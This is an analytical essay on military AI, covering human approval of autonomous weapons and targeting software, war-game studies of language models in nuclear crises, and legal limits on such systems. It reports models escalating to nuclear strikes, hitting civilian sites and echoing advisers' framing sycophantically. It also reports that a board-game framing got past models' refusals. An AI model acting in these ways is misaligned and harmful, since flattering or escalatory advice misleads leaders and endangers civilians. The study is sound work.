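The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a war can be just only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could choose badly, the commander could neither predict nor control its choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. If none of them can be blamed, nobody is responsible, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard law lecturer, prepared a legal version of this argument for an Irish parliamentary committee. According to the Irish Examiner's *International treaty to curb military use of AI 'urgent and essential'*, she thinks it would be difficult to hold operators or companies accountable for "the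 unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand".

Sparrow understates the commander's responsibility. A farmer who releases a vicious dog beside a playground is responsible for the child it bites, even though he did not choose the child. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that he cannot predict what it will do is likewise responsible, because he has taken a risk with other people's lives.

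Sparrow's defenders can reply that moral blame is not enough. A war crimes conviction usually requires proof of intent, or at least recklessness, and a commander who relied in good faith on a supplier's tests may have shown neither. But a pilot who makes an honest mistake also commits no crime, and armies still use pilots. Human approval also does not guarantee that anyone will be held responsible for an error. Staff, lawyers and commanders all handled the school in Minab as a target, and the Pentagon has still not publicly held anyone responsible.

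The argument is a good reason to name, before deployment, the person who will answer for a weapon's behaviour. It is a weaker reason to require separate approval for each attack, unless the approver can know things that the person who deployed the weapon could not.

### Killing on a machine's judgment

According to the dignity argument, nobody should take a human life without considering that it is a life, and a machine cannot do this because it only matches data to a category. Killing someone on a machine's judgment therefore wrongs him, even if the machine never makes mistakes and he is an enemy soldier whom an army may lawfully kill. Religious leaders made a related appeal to Congress in an April 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), calling the sanctity of human life "a sacred obligation".

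*AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026), written for the campaign group Article 36, extends the argument from autonomous weapons to software that draws up target lists. In their view, such systems risk treating people "en masse as objects to be processed" and labelling them for violence. They want people to have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems.

Ordinary warfare often fails the same standard. A gunner who shells a trench twenty kilometres away knows nothing about the men in it, and few people think he wrongs them more than a rifleman would. Supporters of a human decision reply that the gunner, or whoever gave him the order, could still have chosen not to fire. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. A machine that correctly classified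 the man as a combatant would have shot him. The reply is weaker in the gunner's case, because this kind of mercy is possible only if someone sees the target.

A harder objection is that if a machine killed half as many bystanders as soldiers do, a family living near a target would have good reason to prefer the machine. Guyot and Moyes answer that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm that civilians have actually suffered, and that armies have so far used AI to attack more often with little human evaluation. That may be right about how armies behave, but it doesn't settle how many additional deaths a government should accept to have a person make each decision. The dignity argument also hardly applies to attacks on objects, since a machine that shoots down a missile or destroys an unmanned radar violates nobody's dignity.

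### Machines' errors and people's errors

War produces situations unlike those in a targeting model's training data, some of them deliberately created by the enemy, and nobody can reliably predict how the model will behave in them. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, contrasts the narrow conditions of air defence with ground fighting and cities, where the military would now like to use such software. Human Rights Watch notes that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another, so tests offer limited reassurance.

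Part of the difficulty is judging people's intentions. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that machines cannot understand the subtle cues that reveal them. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

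Ukrainian commanders reached a similar conclusion for practical reasons. According to GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, published in early 2025, developers could already combine a chip that recognised targets with one that flew the drone, but commanders did not let the combined system attack by itself because it made too many mistakes. Good enough software would remove this objection but not the dignity argument.

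The argument against requiring a human decision on every attack is that people can behave badly in war. Soldiers get tired and frightened, and some take revenge for a dead friend. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine could do better because it need not protect itself. It can hold its fire until the target is confirmed, even if the delay gets it destroyed, and it can compare data from several sensors without fear affecting its judgment. Arkin says armies should use such machines if they harm fewer civilians than soldiers do.

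The weak premise is that machines are better than people at distinguishing fighters from civilians. Calm does not help a robot tell a farmer with a shovel from a fighter with a rifle, and a machine that feels no hatred also lacks Orwell's pity. Dorsey accepts that decision-support tools can help prevent violations of the law, and she cites research on using AI to reduce civilian harm. This supports giving people better information, but it does not show that a machine should decide alone.

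Ramos's experience supports both sides. In August 2009 he was leading an American Ranger platoon in the Afghan mountains, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision. He says autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or in structured airspace, but close combat on the ground depends on judgment.

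His story supports his argument less strongly than he wants, because an experienced officer used his judgment that day, took responsibility at once, and was still wrong. To find out whether software would have done worse, an army would have to test officers alone, software alone, and the two together on the same confusing scenes. The crew was wrong in the *Vincennes* case and the equipment was wrong in the Patriot case, so these accidents give no reason to expect the same option to do best everywhere.

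### Time, rivals and escalation

Some defences have to act faster than a person can. If a warship's radar first detects a sea-skimming missile at 27 kilometres, and the missile flies at 300 metres a second, the crew has about 90 seconds before impact. A missile three times as fast leaves 30 seconds, and the ship needs part of that time to fire and intercept the missile at a safe distance. If several arrive together, an officer who must approve each shot will probably lose the ship.

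When an enemy missile is already in the air, there may be too little time for a person to approve the response. This defeats a rule that a person must approve every attack, but it justifies few other exceptions. A commander who plans to bomb 1,000 sites in a day creates his own time pressure, and Human Rights Watch argues that self-imposed pressure cannot excuse skipped precautions.

Military planners worry more broadly about falling behind a rival. They often borrow a model from the American airman John Boyd, who described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side has the advantage. On this model, if human approval slows the loop and an adversary drops approval, the side that keeps it will lose engagements it could have won. Euromaidan Press' *AI makes it possible to automate parts of kill chain* (2026) reports a warning from Danylo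 Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, that democracies which do not invest in military AI may become unable to defend themselves.

Requiring approval would make some Ukrainian drones miss, because a drone cannot receive permission once jamming has cut its link. For planned bombing, approval is less of a burden than its opponents suggest. If an officer spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the work would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 officers. Trained reviewers are scarce, and a proper check also needs analysts and lawyers, but a country that can afford the missiles can also pay for staff to review the targets.

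In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch answers the rivalry argument by citing the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which many countries adopted although some major powers objected. That precedent became weaker in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave the landmine treaty. Countries that fear invasion may abandon limits on autonomy too.

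Speed can also start a war that nobody chose. If two navies let their ships respond automatically, one false alarm could lead to an exchange of fire before an officer on either side understands it. Supporters of human approval say that a pause gives someone time to ask whether the first shot was a mistake. The pause does not always help, because a frightened officer who sees the same false alarm may fire anyway, while a program can be set to wait. The pause is useful mainly because it allows time for news from elsewhere, such as a call from the other side's headquarters. This argument therefore matters most when leaders can talk to each other and the next step would be a large escalation.

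### Which arguments reach software that only recommends

Diplomats and campaigners developed most of these arguments for autonomous weapons, and they carry over unevenly to decision support.

| Argument | Application to software that only recommends |
|---|---|
| Legal duties belong to people | Applies fully, because the officer who approves a target must be able to judge it |
| Someone must be answerable | Applies differently, because an approver exists but may have had no way to find the error |
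| A machine's judgment wrongs the victim | Applies to scores and lists of people, hardly to equipment |
| Models fail in unfamiliar conditions | Applies fully if the reviewer sees only the program's evidence |
| People err, tire and take revenge | Supports using software to check people's decisions |
| Some defences must be very fast | Rarely applies, because waiting for approval already takes too long |
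| Rivals will drop approval | Applies in part, because software can speed up a staff that keeps approval |
| A pause limits escalation | Applies only if the officer uses the pause to seek other information |
| People can judge in advance | Applies when commanders approve whole lists or set a score threshold |

The public seems to distinguish between AI that helps people plan attacks and AI that attacks without human intervention. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a seven-point scale (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). In every country, people gave the lowest average rating to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, though that average was below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. They gave higher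 ratings to software that identifies targets for air strikes or suggests attacks. People who rejected autonomous weapons on principle rated the defence system lower than others did, but this objection hardly predicted their view of military AI in general.

This is evidence only of opinion. The questions did not mention error rates or review times, and the researchers asked them before the war on Iran. People may have been comfortable with software that finds targets because they assumed someone would check its work.

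### An approval that only moves the blame

Required human approval may be only a formality, which complicates the arguments on both sides. At a hearing on 16 September 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, witnesses told the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

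Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, criticised the idea that an approval button amounts to control. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA was concerned that AI gives people less time to decide. Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, said that these systems fail in statistical ways and need to be audited. Another issue in the testimony was that the person who approves an attack remains formally responsible, however little they could have known.

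The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs blame that would otherwise reach the people who designed the system or set its pace, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. If an officer approves forty targets an hour and one is a clinic that the software labelled as a barracks, investigators will find his name on the approval, but they may find no record that a commander asked for that pace.

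Human approval serves none of its purposes when the person approving an attack doesn't exercise judgment. Nobody has made the legal judgment or considered the victim, and the wrong person answers for the death. This weakens the case for requiring human approval. It also weakens the case against new rules, since governments often defend their current practice by saying that a human always decides. Decisions made in advance can also lack judgment, for example if a commander signs whatever limits on area and time the supplier proposed.

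Some supporters accept these objections but still want a human to approve every attack. They argue that an officer who expects to be blamed for mistakes has a reason to demand better evidence, and that nobody else in the process would. This is plausible if the officer can refuse targets without harming his career and has other sources of evidence to check. Otherwise, he only learns to keep records that protect him from blame.

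A bipartisan House bill of July 2026, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a source that is not AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This addresses the real weakness of human approval, which is that approvers lack information from outside the AI, though lawyers would have to settle whether an intercept translated by software counts as a non-AI source. The bill is less strict about the decision to use lethal force, accepting "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so a person who merely watches might be enough. President Trump's June memorandum also leaves oversight undefined, and one of its critics told Small Wars Journal (2026) that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems".

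A fairer arrangement would hold each party responsible for what it could control. The approver would answer for errors he had the time and evidence to find, the commander for the pace and the score threshold, and the supplier for faults it knew about and concealed. An investigator could apply this only if the force had recorded who set the pace and the threshold.

### Three cases

A captain in dangerous waters sets the ship's guns and interceptors to fire automatically at incoming missiles. Waiting for a person to approve each shot could get the crew killed, and the dignity argument doesn't apply when the target is a missile. Ramos also thinks autonomy may work in some places, including at sea. The captain can exercise judgment in advance by restricting the system to objects that fly low, fast and towards the ship. These limits exclude an airliner at cruising height, even if it is flying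 towards the ship, because it isn't low.

The captain still has to decide when to switch the automatic mode on and when to switch it off. The Patriot crews' habit of defaulting to automatic settings shows that a decision made for an emergency can become routine. If the mode lapsed after an hour unless the captain renewed it, he would have to keep reconsidering that decision, but no shot would be slowed.

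Suppose a staff has three days to consider a planned strike on a warehouse that a program ranks first among possible targets. The decision does not have to be made in seconds, and a rival who skipped human approval would gain very little. The legal argument for a human decision is strong here because people can learn a great deal about one building and its use may change. The record of human error is a reason to have software check every old label against new images, as the strike on the Minab school suggests, while a person still makes the decision.

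Requiring a human decision on each attack adds little burden and may prevent a disaster. The requirement should keep the final check that the targeting cycle already includes just before a strike. The main argument against it is that an army may want to hit a thousand buildings at once, but the army can then assign more reviewers or hit fewer buildings on the first day.

When a program scores a population and lists named people as suspected militants, nearly every argument for a human decision applies fully. Whether the law allows an attack on someone who wears no uniform depends on what he does, and a score for phone habits is only indirect evidence of that. A live picture is less help in identifying a person than a tank, because a militant and a civil servant look the same on their doorsteps. The program also judges people one after another by their data, which Guyot and Moyes object to.

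The Lemkin Institute, a group that campaigns against genocide, argues that meaningful control must include considering foreseeable changes in circumstances, and that a twenty-second assessment is not enough. This seems clearly right when someone approves a whole list of targets in advance, because that ignores the possibility that a man on it has left the armed group since the program scored him, or is asleep beside his children. Article 36 and Human Rights Watch go further and want states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until new rules exist.

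An army that fights people without uniforms has to identify them somehow, and analysts working by hand also make mistakes and hold prejudices. Software might clear some suspects by finding evidence that an analyst missed. But a person would still have to decide both whether each suspect is a lawful target and whether to attack at that time and place.

Careful review of that kind takes a lot of analysts' time. Spending two hours on each of the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked would take 74,000 hours, or more than four months of full-time work for 100 analysts. An army that cannot spare that many analysts can shorten the list so that each person on it still gets a careful review.

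## AI advice on strategy and nuclear crises

A government can also ask AI whether to fight at all, or whether a blockade would work better than an air campaign. Such advice may still be dangerous, even though it doesn't involve choosing a building to bomb.

### Slower decisions, weaker checks

Strategic decisions usually take longer than tactical ones. In October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy at first leaned towards bombing them. He argued with his advisers for several days, then chose a naval blockade instead. The recorded deliberations of his committee run to 43 hours, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises.

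More people also take part, including diplomats, intelligence chiefs and commanders, who can each bring their own information and object to a recommendation. If a program ranked an air campaign first, a government would still have to authorise the campaign, move its forces and choose targets before any weapon was fired, and it could stop at any of those steps.

These are real advantages, but the stakes are much higher than in tactical targeting. A president who misjudges a rival's intentions may start a war involving thousands of strikes, each of which could kill a family if an officer approves the wrong target.

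Strategic advice is also harder to check than target recognition. An army can test a vision model on photographs of buildings whose contents it already knows, and count the mistakes. It cannot do this for the claim that a blockade will make a rival back down. Even after the crisis, nobody can observe what would have happened if the country had chosen an air campaign instead. There are few past cases to learn from, especially for nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. Suppliers therefore cannot measure how often their advice prevents a nuclear war the way they can measure how often their software recognises rocket launchers.

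Strategic decisions do not always allow extra time, and the most serious one could be among the fastest. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes less. Officials warned of such an attack may have only minutes to judge the warning.

A head of government has the right to refuse a program's advice and, in most crises, has time to consider it. But she may lack independent grounds to doubt it.

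### One crisis, two briefs

Suppose a neighbouring state moves twelve missile launchers out of their garrison during an exercise. The president's security adviser thinks an attack is coming. He tells a language model that the enemy is preparing to strike and asks for three ways to respond by tonight. The model suggests bombing the launchers, disabling the neighbour's communications with a cyberattack, or putting the country's own missiles on alert.

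Another adviser gives the model the same reports but asks what could explain the movement. The model lists an attack, an exercise, and fear of being attacked. It suggests waiting for the next satellite pass and calling the neighbour's headquarters.

Neither answer has to contain a false statement. They differ because of framing, the effect that a question's wording and the choice of facts have on the answer. By the time the president reads the first brief, her adviser and the model have already narrowed her decision. She can reject any of the brief's three options, but all of them are hostile, and the brief gives her no reason to think that waiting is possible.

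Language models can be too quick to agree with users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Developers train the models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like answers that agree with them. If a president's adviser tells a model that he suspects an attack, the model may repeat his suspicion in more confident language. The president then hears that both her adviser and the model predict an attack, although the model's prediction came from the adviser.

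Human staff also frame questions and flatter their superiors, but Kennedy's advisers could disagree with one another because they came from different departments. If every department asks the same model, their separate briefs may all omit the same thing without anyone noticing.

### The first war games with language models

Researchers have tested how models behave in crises mainly through war games, in which players choose actions for real or imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in such games without human players. In each game, one model controlled all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing each nation's actions from 27 options that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike.

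The researchers ran ten games for each model in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack, or no conflict. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant move towards peace. Average escalation was higher at the end of the games than at the beginning, but most of the increases were not statistically significant.

Models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm rarely launched nuclear strikes. In the scenario without an initial conflict, strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without that training chose nuclear strikes about 7 per cent of the time, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

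These models are now several generations old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. It also warns that nobody has a method for verifying that a model will avoid catastrophic escalation.

Rivera's games had no human players for comparison. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president after Chinese militia boats surrounded a US carrier group near Taiwan. In the second half of the game, an American AI weapon misfired and killed some of the Chinese crews. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams facing the same crisis.

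Overall, the models' choices resembled the experts'. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. Where the models differed from the experts, they were not always more violent. The simulated teams were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use the AI weapon to find targets.

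The models were poor at simulating disagreement. Lamparth and colleagues found that the simulated team members kept up a "farcical harmony", and that describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A president who used such a model to simulate her cabinet's objections might wrongly conclude that there were none.

The president in the game had three priorities: to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. When the models were given this list, GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely to choose to hold fire unless fired upon. The models may have given most weight to the first priority, as the president had asked. But a leader who included the third priority to encourage restraint could have received more aggressive advice.

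### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

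At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer and happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that simulated accidents replaced it with all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

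Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 the most. Without one, it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. With one, it always crossed the threshold and won 75 per cent of its games against other models. It would have seemed cautious if tested only without deadlines. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not completely separate their effect from that of the story, but real crisis briefs also tend to come with deadlines.

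The game's rules explain part of the violence. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A large enough lead in territory won the game. A model that made concessions would therefore have fallen behind, so never making any may have been good play. Payne suggests instead that training may make models reluctant to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Researchers can't separate these explanations from the effect of the scoring using these games alone, but they could run the same crises under rules that reward a negotiated end.

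### Civilian targets

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted Rivera's design to examine which targets models would attack. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 games of 14 turns, controlling six nations. The 30 available actions included strikes on five kinds of civilian site, such as hospitals and refugee camps.

| Model | Games with at least one strike on a civilian site | Average civilian strikes per game |
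|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

Each strike appears to break the rule of distinction, so no army should want an adviser that proposes one. However, the table makes these strikes look more common than they were, because it counts every game in which any of the six nations made at least one. Each nation could take up to three actions per turn, so a game could include up to 252 actions. If the models took the maximum number, about 1.4 per cent of Llama's actions were strikes on civilian sites.

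Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate how many civilians would die in a strike on each type of civilian or dual-use target, such as a railway station. The average estimate for the targets that models chose rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A short test at the start of a crisis might therefore miss the worst advice. Drinkall acknowledges that half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that there were no human players to show what officers would have done.

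### Small changes to the question

Two studies from August 2026 put models in a role closer to an adviser's. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the US military. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend an action. They varied the wording and the country in the leading role to produce 9,514 questions. Each model answered every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

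In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending the threat or use of nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM). Most of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Two of the five options were nuclear, so random choice would have selected one 40 per cent of the time. The models clearly tended to avoid the nuclear options.

The models' inconsistency may matter more to a leader than their average answer. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, even though only the order of the options changed. An adviser who asks once and receives a carefully reasoned answer may not realise that asking again would produce a different recommendation. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but it would also let the adviser choose the answer he liked.

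Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the crisis threatened the country's survival and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. The researchers always added these sentences together, so the result does not show which one mattered.

Seven of the eight also chose nuclear options most often when North Korea was asking. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may be strategically appropriate, since countries have different forces and enemies. But an analyst using a model to predict North Korea's behaviour could mistake the country's reputation in the training data for knowledge of its leaders.

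The study's scenarios on arms control and on acquiring nuclear weapons included a local official's opinion, which could have been used to test for sycophancy. But the researchers never left the opinion out, so nobody can tell whether the models were deferring to it.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise an imaginary country that could launch a nuclear attack on a defenceless rival, and changed only the language within each scenario. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of trials in English and in none in Japanese. GPT-5.2 and three other models launched at least 83 per cent of the time in every language and scenario.

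Touchent then told Claude which language to reason in. When the question was in English, Claude launched 93 per cent of the time if told to reason in English and 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. Without either instruction, it had launched 40 per cent of the time. An instruction to reason in English sounds like a harmless request to think carefully, so a government could easily add one to a military system without suspecting that it would alter the advice.

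The launch rates are weak evidence about real crises because a launch always guaranteed victory, the rival could not retaliate, and the instructions never mentioned civilians. Touchent presented the problem as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. These refusals also suggest that a safeguard that works on a plain question may fail when an official calls the same question an exercise.

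### From games to real leaders

In these experiments, the language of analysis, a few added sentences and simple repetition all changed models' strategic recommendations, though none of these should determine a choice between peace and war. Models also differed enough that a government choosing a supplier may unknowingly choose a more or less aggressive adviser.

These war games do not show how often models would recommend war to a real president. In most of them, models acted as leaders and received simplified facts and a fixed list of actions. No real lives were at stake, and some of the rules rewarded attack. Armed forces may also use versions of the models that suppliers have trained differently. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that there are still few systematic studies comparing models with people in realistic simulations.

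Outside games, models can be more measured. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), researchers asked models to assess a war as it unfolded. The models generally expected a regional war with worldwide economic effects, and "did not default to apocalyptic sensationalism". This does not contradict Payne, because predicting events is a different task from recommending actions. It suggests that a model may be more useful for describing a crisis than for choosing the response.

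None of the games tested whether officials would come to rely too heavily on a model's advice, as Rivera and colleagues warn they may. A better experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis, randomly vary whether the model's brief includes an option to wait, and record what they decide. If officials who never saw that option seldom thought of it themselves, the brief would have strongly influenced their decisions.

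### Keeping the launch decision human

Governments have set firmer limits on AI for nuclear weapons than for any other military use. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

In the best-known statement on the subject, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024. The statement mattered because the two governments agreed on little else about military AI. But it was a political statement with no inspections, and neither country can examine the other's command system to check whether it is complying.

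The US defence act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed the following month, states a related policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. One of those safeguards is the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy carries no penalty, and it protects the steps after the president's decision more clearly than the analysis before it.

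The Biden administration's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. This makes it the only American commitment discussed here that clearly covers advice. It is also the easiest to abandon, since a later administration can replace the review without asking Congress.

The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", Liang reports. Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. The draft leaves out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had included in her own bill on 2 June.

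The launch decision is well suited to a firm rule because it is a single act, almost everyone agrees on who should perform it, and a country gains little by handing it to a machine if its leaders expect to survive long enough to decide. The main temptation to automate it is deterrence. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might find that attractive.

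### Warning, assessment and options

A president's decision to launch would depend on earlier work to detect an attack, judge what the enemy intends, and prepare possible responses. The four American commitments treat that work differently.

| Commitment | Decision to launch | Warning and assessment | Preparing options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Humans keep control | Not covered | Not covered |
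| *Nuclear Posture Review*, 2022 | Human in the loop | AI may help, with a human in the loop for critical actions | AI may help, with a human in the loop for critical actions |
| Defence act for 2025 | People must act to carry out the president's decision | Open to AI that does not compromise safeguards | Open to AI that does not compromise safeguards |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | AI prohibited | Apparently open to AI | Apparently open to AI |

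Decisions in a nuclear crisis can depend heavily on whether a warning is correct. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles and ground radar had not confirmed one. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. A rule that only a human may launch would not have corrected the warning. Petrov could doubt it because he had his own expectation of what an attack would look like and a second kind of sensor to consult.

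AI might improve warning by comparing satellite and radar data faster than people can, so a complete ban could make false alarms harder to catch. As with conventional targets, the comparison is worth little if one model interprets both sources. None of the commitments requires that a warning to a president rest on separate evidence.

Framing has more influence on assessment. The Senate draft would permit a model to summarise a rival's movements as preparations for a first strike, because the summary is not a decision to launch. But a president who believes the summary may think she will lose her own missiles if she waits. The 2022 review would put a person in the loop, but as in targeting, that person could satisfy the wording by approving without a real check.

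Gillibrand's omitted ban would matter most when planners prepare options. American planners prepare nuclear strike options before any crisis, and a president under attack would choose among them in minutes. Software that helps select the targets could therefore shape the president's decision years in advance. Under the Senate draft, the software could choose the targets in every option as long as a person decided whether to launch.

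Planners have time to do this work themselves in peacetime, so a ban would not slow them much. It would still need to define targeting carefully. Using software to correct the coordinates of a known missile silo is different from using it to pick a city's power stations as new targets, and software that estimates civilian deaths might lead planners to take those stations off the list.

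## Applying the adviser rules to AI systems

Several rules for military advisers have rough equivalents for software that helps an army choose targets. The War Powers Resolution lists the acts that count as sending an American adviser into a war, and a ban on AI in nuclear targeting would similarly limit what software does. Governments have also limited where advisers go and how many there are, and specified who must accompany them. Under international law, it also matters how directly a person's help leads to harm.

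### Barred outputs

For AI systems, banning certain outputs is the equivalent of limiting an adviser's duties. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit three military uses of AI, and the first listed in her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) is launching or detonating nuclear weapons. Guyot and Moyes go furthest by calling for a halt to AI target recommendations. They also want new rules to stop AI from being the "primary basis" for life and death decisions.

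A ban on target recommendations would cover Gospel, Lavender and Maven's ranked lists, but an army could avoid it by changing the form of the output. A program might shade each building on a map darker the more closely it resembles a known rocket store. The map would contain no recommendation, but officers would look at the darkest building first. The Americans in Wiesbaden did something similar when they called targets "points of interest". The ban would be harder to avoid if it covered any output that staff use to pick out particular people or places for attack. A "primary basis" rule is weaker, because an officer who glances at each name can claim that he relied mainly on his own judgment.

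"Coordinate" is the verb in section 8(c) of the War Powers Resolution that applies best to AI systems, out of the four listed there, because Maven does similar work when it matches units and weapons to targets. "Accompany" has no useful equivalent, because software on a soldier's tablet goes wherever he goes, whether it translates road signs or chooses targets.

Legislators can also reserve a function for people in public service. Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions* describes a provision in an annual US defence bill that reserves an "inherently governmental function" in this way. The provision appears to be aimed at companies that want to own parts of the Golden Dome missile shield and lease them to the Pentagon. The bill does not address the same business model for targeting software such as Maven. Even if it did, an Air Force officer could comply by running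 a company's program himself, no matter how many of the decisions the program made.

### Barred networks and headquarters

An army could keep targeting software off the networks that control weapons. Blanchard and Bruun report that some experimental programmes connect decision support directly to fire control, so that the AI can cue a weapon automatically. Without that connection, a person would have to transfer each recommendation. Inspectors could check compliance by examining the network, without asking officers about their reasoning. But a person can copy coordinates from one screen to another without considering them, in which case the separation would only delay the process by a few seconds.

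Another version would allow the software at senior headquarters but not in brigades and battalions. Anna Greipl of the Geneva Academy gives this some support in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), where she thinks much of AI's potential to improve military decisions lies well beyond the tactical level. But senior headquarters also make tactical decisions. Central Command's staff handled individual buildings in Iran, so a rule based on level of command would have let the software rank those buildings.

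### Caps on nominations

Limiting the number of targets that software may nominate in a day would be more useful than limiting the number of copies of a program, because one copy can serve every headquarters. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes a sworn declaration from June 2026 by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He said that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, an average of about 21 targets an hour.

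The cap on targets should depend on how many people are available to review them. Twelve reviewers who each work eight hours and need half an hour per target can handle 192 targets a day. A commander who wanted more would need more reviewers. This would address the shortage of review that seems to have occurred in both Gaza and Iran.

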